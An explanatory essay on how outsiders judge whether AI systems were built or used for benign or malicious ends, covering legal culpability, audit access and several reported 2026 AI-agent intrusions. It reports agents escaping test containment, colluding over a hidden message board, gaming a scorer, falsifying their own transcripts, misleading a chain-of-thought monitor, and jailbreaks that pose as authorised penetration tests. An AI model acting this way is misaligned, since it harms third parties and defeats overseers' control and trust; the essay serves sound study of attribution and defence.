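# Telling AI systems built for benign purposes from those built for malicious ones

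## What it means for an AI system to be built for good or bad purposes

Telling AI systems built for benign purposes from those built for malicious ones is a problem for people who did not build them. A company that finds an unfamiliar program running in its network, or a government department about to buy a model from a foreign supplier, has to judge what the people behind it intended. Usually they have little to go on apart from what the system did and the traces it left. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, believed for five days that criminals had broken into it. Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that OpenAI then announced that its own models had broken in while it was testing them.

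A model is the trained part of an AI system, and its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. The developer is the person or organization that trained or modified the model. The operator, who may be someone other than the developer, runs the system and sets its task. An agent is a model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps without a human directing each one.

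### Four things that can be benign or harmful

Asking whether a system is "good" or "bad" combines four separate questions: what the developer wanted, what the operator wanted, whether a third party took control of the system, and how the model itself behaved, regardless of what anyone wanted. The system is hard to classify only when the answers conflict.

A model built with good intentions can be used for harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the developer's own account of one such case. Anthropic has safeguards against misuse of its Claude models, but it still found an espionage campaign running on them. An investigator who traced the attack back to the model would have found a company that was trying to prevent such attacks.

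An AI system built for good purposes can also be hijacked. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Someone can therefore steer an agent by planting an instruction in a web page or stored document that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial advice firm deploys an assistant from an outside supplier. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Prompt injection is one possible cause. If it is the right one, the developer and the firm both meant well, and the only malicious person is the one who planted the instruction and never touched the model, but clients would still see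 an adviser promoting a fraud.

An AI system can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python software library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) contains his account. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said its assignment was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. A short file setting out the agent's personality contained the lines "Don't stand down", "Have strong opinions" and "Don't be an asshole", but it included no instruction to attack anyone.

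Shambaugh, the victim, still had doubts because the operator was anonymous and could have made up the file. He put 75% on the agent having acted without direction, 20% on the operator having ordered or approved the attack, and 5% on a human pretending to be an agent. That left a 25% chance that a person intended the attack, even though the incident was unusually well documented and he had something close to a confession.

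### Models sold for crime

Some sellers openly market AI systems for crime. According to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), a user of a hacking forum introduced WormGPT on 28 June 2023, advertising the language model to cybercriminals as a mainstream chatbot without the limits. Its developer closed it in mid-2023 and blamed bad publicity, but Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that the brand and the subscription business continued after the closure. A successor, WormGPT 4, costs $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, according to TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware*. A rival, KawaiiGPT, is free.

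The seller's purpose is easy to identify in these cases, but the origin of the underlying model is less clear. SecurityWeek reports that the makers of WormGPT 4 will not say whether they trained a model for crime or found a lasting way around the safeguards of someone else's. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market had settled on "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which sellers offer a way past the safeguards of commercial models and few have a model of their own. Many "criminal models" are therefore models built for benign purposes to which criminals resell access, and their weights may be identical to those behind an ordinary office assistant.

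An announced purpose is also a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes tests of a newer product and advises defenders to "watch, not fear" this class of tool.

### The same weights for defence and attack

Measuring a model does not reveal its purpose. Suppose a hospital's security team and a criminal gang have identical copies of a model. The security team uses its copy to break into the hospital's own network and list the vulnerabilities, while the gang uses its copy to break into the same network and demand a ransom. Both uses require the same skill, because finding a vulnerability to fix it and finding one to exploit it are the same work until the last step.

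Underground forums promote their models as hacking assistants or as "dual-use penetration testing tools", according to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*. Penetration testing is the lawful practice of breaking into a client's systems with the client's agreement, so sellers can use the term to make a malicious model sound legitimate. A sinister name is also weak evidence of a model's purpose. The security company Rapid7 contrasts FraudGPT, whose makers had malicious intent, with DarkBERT, which began as academic research into cybercrime.

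Companies that build safeguards also have difficulty telling good purposes from bad ones. According to Cameron, when Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the July intrusion, the models refused because their safety features could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. Even missing safeguards are weak evidence of bad intent. WormGPT's seller advertised that it had none, but OpenAI had also left safeguards off in the test that led to the intrusion, to measure the most its models could do.

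A model's weights can carry behaviour that somebody planted there. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase or signs that the model is working on a government's software. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or institution in many situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that beneficiary the principal, who might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. Its definition requires that the loyalty be concealed from operators, auditors and users.

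In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that the difference is partly that a secret loyalty does not need a trigger, and partly the ability it requires. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would have to work out for itself how to help its principal in situations the principal never foresaw. They judged that models could not yet do this. Researchers have already trained models that meet a looser definition, which requires only that the model covertly advance the principal's interests.

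Either way of planting a backdoor produces another mismatch, in which an operator runs the backdoored model in good faith. The developer may also be innocent, if an insider or an outsider tampered with the training. A backdoor is strong evidence that somebody had a purpose, but identifying that person is a separate inquiry.

### What different kinds of access can settle

How well an outsider can judge an AI system's purpose depends on what they can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access.

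With black-box access, an examiner can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. This shows what the system does in the situations the examiner tries, but nobody can try them all, and Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that this kind of testing does not reliably find. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

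White-box access lets investigators examine a model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and train it further to see what behavior emerges. They can use it to investigate what the model is able and disposed to do, including things no one has yet seen it do, but it does not reveal the reasons behind those abilities and dispositions. For example, a bias toward one company's products could look much the same inside the model whether the developer ordered it, an employee secretly added it, or it came from unbalanced data.

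Finding out why a system was built the way it was requires the maker's records, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. The records are evidence of how the model came to be as it is and who decided what, which is probably as close as a technical inquiry can get to purpose. But they come from the party under suspicion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Only at the highest could auditors rule out that the company was deceiving them about something material, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

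Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. A business that deploys another company's model typically has this kind of access, which includes the logs, the standing instructions and the record of what the agent did with its tools. This material is often the most useful for judging the operator's purpose, since it includes what the operator told the agent to do. Signs of a hijack would also appear there.

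In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, an AI financial adviser steers clients systematically, and what each party can find out about the cause depends on its access. The supplier, which holds the weights and the training data, links the behaviour to poisoned examples in late-stage training data and reports this with high confidence. The firm, which has logs but no weights, can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reports with medium confidence. An outside regulator can show that the steering happened but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs, and it learns that the supplier has since updated the model. Prompt injection was therefore the wrong theory, but the regulator could not have found that out alone. Even the supplier's finding does not identify who poisoned the data. The confidence levels are invented too, but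 it is plausible that, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude, the party first harmed often has the least access to the evidence that best explains an incident.

### Degrees of fault

Criminal law has long used finer categories of intention than good and bad. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, recognises four states of mind. A person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they fail to notice such a risk but should have. For both recklessness and negligence, the lapse must be gross.

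The Model Penal Code defines four levels of culpability, which can be applied to the developer of an agent that empties a stranger's bank account. A developer who trained the agent to steal acted purposely. One who supplied it to a thief for some other reason, such as the fee, but was certain the thief would use it to steal, acted knowingly. One who tested it on a live network, aware that it might stray, was reckless, and one who never checked whether the network was live was negligent. The code deliberately leaves out the word "malicious". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the code urges legislatures to drop terms like "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning. If malicious purpose means an intention that the system harm or deceive others, it falls under acting purposely. A careless developer lacks that intention, though the damage may be just as great.

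A lack of malicious intent is not always a legal defence. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling which upheld his conviction, describes his goal as demonstrating that network security was inadequate. He meant the worm to take up little computing time, so it checked whether each machine already had a copy and moved on if the answer was "yes". Because a defender could fake that answer, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He underestimated how often the check would happen. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but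 the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American federal law against hacking, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage as well as to get into other people's computers. The court held that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access, which Morris had certainly intended.

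A system administrator that November could have seen that the worm guessed passwords, was hard to detect, and came from a machine at MIT, which Morris had chosen to disguise its origin. This evidence pointed to an attacker, and legally Morris was one, but it would not have revealed that he wanted to make a point about security.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the July intrusion differs from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". One answer is that Morris chose to enter other people's machines. OpenAI's staff, on the facts disclosed so far, chose to run a test inside a closed environment, and the models found the way out and picked the target. Cameron surveys law firms' early opinions and concludes that it is unsettled whose intent would count under the American statute. England's Computer Misuse Act requires a person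 who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and it is not obvious who that would be. One of the firms raises negligence as an alternative. A future lapse of the same kind may look reckless rather than negligent, because OpenAI has since written that it expects such incidents to become more common. A developer that has published such a warning will find it hard to claim that it had not noticed the risk.

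### "Going rogue"

Some critics think talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the people who made the decisions. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," the social scientist Hannes Cools said in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The security site WeLiveSecurity faults the people who set the task without firm boundaries, and notes that one of them forgot to supply a file the agents needed. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the episode was more about containment than about an attacker.

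All of this seems right but incomplete. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, replied in the same KTVU report that the system did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models broke into outsiders' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged the human error but also faulted the models for recklessness and for explaining away signs that their targets were real. Its staff then recreated one of the scenarios in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic concedes that a simulation may not predict conduct on the real internet. But every model had the same faulty set-up, so the set-up alone cannot explain the difference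 between their rates.

People trained those models too, so they are still responsible for the training, though their fault is probably recklessness or negligence rather than purpose. The critics' point is strongest for outsiders, for a reason the critics do not stress. When the developer and the operator say "It went rogue", they are making a claim about their own intentions, and someone who had ordered the break-in would have every reason to say the same.

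## What victims could know: the AI intrusions of 2026

Hugging Face had to judge the July intrusion before anyone had explained it. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, but by its own account it did not realise until 20 July that they were responsible. Most of the detailed accounts, including Hugging Face's own, were written after OpenAI gave its explanation, which can make the evidence seem much clearer than it was at the time.

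### The Hugging Face intrusion day by day

On 8 July OpenAI began a round of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard test) in which an agent tries to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The earliest action that Hugging Face later recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Hugging Face could have seen very little that day or the next, because the agents were still working mostly on other people's machines. It learned of those actions from logs it later retrieved from one of the machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, together more than a quarter of the total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established from OpenAI's internal records that agents started trying to open Hugging Face accounts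 and asking for access to private datasets on 10 July, but such requests are ordinary on a site that hosts datasets.

The compromise of Hugging Face's own systems ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. noze reports 7,677 actions on the Saturday, 3,892 on the Sunday and 1,130 on the Monday, with the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC that day. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. Once staff were looking, they could tell that somebody with stolen credentials (passwords and access keys) was moving through their internal systems at machine speed, but not who it was.

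Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". By then, staff had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events with an open-weight model, because commercial models had refused the work, and had separated the real damage from what they took to be decoy activity. The agent appeared to run on a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) made for security research, but staff did not know which model it used. They had found no tampering with public models or datasets, and had reported the incident to law enforcement.

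Hugging Face suggested that the model might have been either a commercial one whose safeguards the attacker had broken or an open-weight one without restrictions. Both possibilities assumed that an outsider had picked up a model in order to attack somebody. It was actually a developer's own model, running in that developer's own test. Hugging Face's assumption was reasonable, since investigators naturally think first of the kinds of cases they already know, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later called this incident "possibly the first of its kind".

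OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August; the later date comes from the company's written report.) Hugging Face had no reason to treat the question differently from any other worried customer's, and if anything would have counted OpenAI among the possible victims.

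OpenAI's inquiries connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. A monitoring alert the day before had led its security staff to unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then searched an account on an outside storage service where the agents had left files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it answered that it had already replaced two because its attacker had taken them. It added that its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of an OpenAI server.

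Hugging Face's evidence therefore included the name of an OpenAI machine. That alone would have been weak grounds for an accusation, because the attacker could have been working through a server it had compromised at OpenAI, or could have planted the name to mislead. The hostname became strong evidence once OpenAI could combine it with the credentials and the storage account, which it had found independently. News coverage had not caught up, and on the same day Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still presented the case as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

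On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable, unreleased model. Many other details were not yet public. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted on 29 July that nobody outside the company yet knew exactly when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. The FBI would not comment on the case.

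OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an unauthorised channel, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired what it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the round that reached Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. They are relevant to whether the company was negligent or reckless, but Hugging Face had no access to them.

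### Clues that pointed both ways

On 27 July Hugging Face published its reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, sorted into about 6,280 clusters. Schneier quotes the summary, in which Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving its problems. OpenAI helped with the reconstruction, and Hugging Face already knew whose agents they were, so it is unknown whether Hugging Face would have inferred the same motive on its own.

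With hindsight the evidence divides into clues that suggested a test and clues that suggested a crime. Each of them had another plausible explanation.

| Clue | What it suggested | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| A harness apparently made for security research | A test, or researchers at work | Criminals can use the same software |
| Among customers' content, the agents opened only five datasets, apparently linked to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym | Somebody wanted to cheat on a test | Solutions to such benchmarks are working attacks on software, which a criminal could also use |
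| The agents only simulated destructive commands to cloud services | An operator who wished to avoid damage | A spy avoids damage too, because damage attracts attention |
| Stolen credentials | A criminal | An agent cheating on a test needs a way in as much as a thief does |
| Encrypted commands and apparent decoys | Somebody hiding from investigators | Hired penetration testers hide as well, to find out whether the client will notice them |

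Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, provided the clue about simulated commands and told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The clue is good evidence that the agents weren't doing that kind of harm, but weaker evidence that they were harmless, since they also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and staff messaging.

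The recovered logs provided a stronger clue. Hugging Face could match some of the logged actions to evaluation submissions, which are answers an agent hands in for marking. An ordinary intruder has nobody to submit answers to. But a submission could show only that the agent was taking a test, not who was running the test or whether that person had aimed the agent at Hugging Face on purpose. Tracing the benchmark to its makers would have led to the wrong people, because ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's run.

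The techniques did not help much either. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis by the Internet Storm Center of SANS, a security training body, describes them as familiar and only the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", as new. Given what Hugging Face knew on 16 July, a criminal or a spy was the sensible first guess. The research harness was only a reason to keep open the possibility of a runaway test.

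### What only the transcripts could show

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Each transcript contains the commands an agent issued and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Hugging Face had recovered many of the commands but did not have the reasoning.

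The outsiders' account describes many more participants than the victim's. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent". Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that had found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate all the agents from one another.

The motive also turned out to differ from the one OpenAI and Hugging Face had both given in July, that the models were looking for the test's solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving anything. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way, so they went into Hugging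 Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They would have opened much the same datasets if they had been looking for solutions, so even a thorough study of Hugging Face's own records was unlikely to reveal which motive they had.

A victim also could not have known how the agents viewed their own conduct. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. They were also generally inclined to help other agents. These findings contradict Forlini's suggestion in late July that the models might not even have considered what they were doing to be cheating. Nor could a victim have known why activity fell on 12 July. Many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and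 the attack had produced little of use for deceiving the scorer. A victim might have credited its own defences, or supposed that the intruder had found what it wanted.

The most valuable finding about purpose is where the attack came from. Wijk and colleagues could trace it from the first requests for help on the message board, through several joint projects to deceive the scorer, to the search for Hugging Face credentials. This is good evidence that the agents chose the target themselves and that no one at OpenAI gave it to them. Without the transcripts, an outsider would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

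The researchers say their inquiry mainly covered 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation, so it does not independently confirm when the company realised what had happened. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

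The transcripts were slightly unreliable too. To look honest to the scorer, agents experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some successful falsification. All of it was small in scale, and in the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, never people. This probably does little damage to the main findings, but an investigator with full access still has to check whether the record is true.

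### Anthropic's victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Anthropic started on 23 July, checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents by the next day. By the time Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, the company had reached two of the three organisations concerned. Neither had detected anything, whereas Hugging Face had known that it had an intruder.

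All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. It didn't know that a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

In the most damaging case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. If the company had noticed the attack, it would have seen an ordinary data theft. Its logs could not have shown that the intruder had mistaken it for the fictional company.

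In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in roughly an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. Anthropic writes that the model did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package, so anyone looking for its reasons for choosing that victim would have found none. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package without needing to know who had made it or why. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

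Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own goals or conduct). It argued that the models had been misinformed and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, in which they repeatedly referred to a simulation.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In further experiments, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results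 from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. This suggests that the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but that its reasoning leaned toward whatever conclusion let it continue.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. The internal model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but the model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

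I find the September account more convincing, partly because it is based on experiments and partly because it is less flattering to the company that published it.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows that a model's stated reasoning can mislead. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

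The first review had also been incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. It has agreed to let METR independently investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

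Anthropic had the complete record of every run and did not have to trace anyone, but it still took about two months to find the fourth incident and correct its explanation of the first three. A victim working from server logs could not have made that correction.

### Taiwan: a hostile purpose and an unnamed operator

Agents also broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, and in this case somebody almost certainly meant them to. Dream, an Israeli security company, published its findings on 12 August. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the operation ran in 12 waves over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents working in parallel. They cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

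Investigators could be confident about the purpose because they had the attackers' own files. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream found them in a 160-megabyte online archive of nearly 1,400 files. Dream therefore had inside access somewhat like METR's and Redwood's at OpenAI, but without the operator's consent.

The operators had got around the models' safeguards by describing the work as authorised penetration testing. An investigator who found only those instructions might have concluded that the test was legitimate. Hugging Face had faced the reverse case, a real test that looked like a crime. The targets are much better evidence of the operators' purpose. The agents took personnel records from the justice ministry and went on to probe a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. An investigator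 can also simply ask the supposed client whether it authorised a test. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs called the activity an attack.

Accounts differ on how much the agents did alone. Dream called the operation "near-autonomous", while the ministry described a mixture of manual work and help from AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), pointed out that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. Judging by the transcripts, nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or made attacking it the objective.

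The operator's identity is much less certain than the purpose. The ministry said it had fully investigated the sources of the attack, but it publicly described them only as overseas and did not mention China. CyberScoop refers to "suspected Chinese hackers", while TechRadar's *World first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* states that China launched the attack. SecureWorld notes that neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed where the attackers came from. TechRadar's claim goes beyond the published evidence, and outsiders cannot easily check it because Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

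## Judging an agent by what it does

Dream had the Taiwan attackers' files, and the outside researchers at OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning. But most defenders have only a record of what happened on their own machines: which commands ran, which program started which, which outside addresses each machine contacted, who logged in with which credentials, and when.

Security software uses rules to judge this record. Each rule describes a pattern that investigators have seen in attacks, such as a script reading the passwords saved in a browser. When activity matches a rule, the software either blocks it or silently logs it. One match is rarely conclusive, so the software also adds matches together, and an analyst reviews them if they pass a threshold. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion because several signals fitted together. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the case, explains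 in an article for SANS that the agents' reconnaissance had appeared as weak probes, each below the threshold.

The actions these rules describe were decent evidence of malicious purpose when hardly anyone except attackers did these things, but ordinary coding agents now do them too.

### Coding agents that trip the alarms

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, counts the rules that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex set off on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. By number of machines affected, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocks, and rules against suspicious ways of running code for 28.8%. Among matches that the software only logged, the largest groups were evasion of defences (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), the category for traffic between a hacked machine and whoever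 directs it.

The credential rule that fired most often blocks programs that decrypt data stored by a browser. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a popular add-on that lets a coding agent operate a web browser and decrypts the browser's data in the process. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule should have fired. Another rule, more than five years old, detects a way of formatting commands that malware authors used to lightly disguise them. Coding agents happen to format commands similarly, so Sophos has had to narrow the rule.

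The agents' behavior after being blocked is more troubling for defenders. Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site using a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files, a well-known trick among intruders, and Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried again a second later with a small change, made several more attempts about ten minutes later, and then switched to a different Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Analysts used to treat this kind of switching as a sign of a live intruder, because a simple script fails and stops, but Sophos now finds that harmless agents do it routinely.

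Some cases remained unclear even to Sophos. Claude Code, running with its permission checks turned off, shut down a user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the passwords saved in Windows. Sophos says this alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call. In another case, Cursor tried to write a file into the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically, a common way for an intruder to keep access after a restart. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have its contents and could not confirm the intent.

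Sophos calls the study a first pass. It reports shares of alerts but not how many agents ran without causing any, so it cannot show how often an ordinary agent triggers a rule. It does show that benign and malicious agents can behave alike. Sophos expects to exempt well-known coding agents from some of the rules. Such an exemption risks also covering a coding agent that an outsider has hijacked through prompt injection, since the program's name would be the same. Sophos would keep other rules as they are, because it considers decrypting a browser's passwords risky whoever does it.

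### What the signs are signs of

Speed usually suggests that an intruder is a machine, but it is weak evidence of AI because simple scripts have attacked servers at machine speed for decades. Adaptation usually suggests intelligence, but human intruders adapt too. An intruder that changes its method to suit each obstacle, within a second or two and on many machines at once, is probably an AI agent. Text left behind by the agent can be even better evidence. According to SANS, Hugging Face's responders found the agents' monologues scattered through the attack records. These signs don't indicate an agent's purpose, because Codex would show the same ones while fetching Python.

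Investigators could once use an attacker's skill to help guess who they were facing, because only states and a few criminal groups could run long campaigns against many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator had all sustained such campaigns with Claude's help.

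An investigator can learn more about purpose from the choice of target. One operator in the same report, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The operator also spent days taking that software apart, which a thief after money would have had little reason to do.

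But only someone who can see many victims would notice that pattern. The same operator broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi to reach particular guests. A wifi company with only its own logs would have seen an intruder interfering with guests' connections, and might reasonably have suspected fraud. An agent's choice of target can also mislead if it was a mistake, as when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one.

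What an intruder takes is also useful evidence of its goal, except for credentials, which almost every intruder needs whatever the goal. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, who usually went straight for databases of customer records. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and then posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom.

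A ransom demand is the strongest of these signs because the attacker states their purpose in it. But it comes after the theft, and spies do not send one. Friendly contact with the victim does not rule out extortion, and a company that knew only about that contact could mistake the attacker for a helpful researcher. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

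### Decoys

Defenders can gather evidence by setting up a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks vulnerable. It has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to break in is at least out of place. Researchers have adapted honeypots to test whether a visitor is an AI.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy server that the research group Palisade put on the open internet. It uses prompt injection, normally an attacker's technique, for defence. The decoy's welcome message, files and answers to common commands contain hidden instructions that ask a language model to do something that requires understanding the text. Ordinary scripts cannot follow these instructions but humans can, so the decoy also measures response time, since humans need several seconds to read and type. Reworr and Volkov's own test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds.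 Ordinary bots also respond quickly, averaging 0.67 seconds, so the timing test works only in combination with the instructions.

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of them possibly by AI agents. One visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents, and three that passed both tests.

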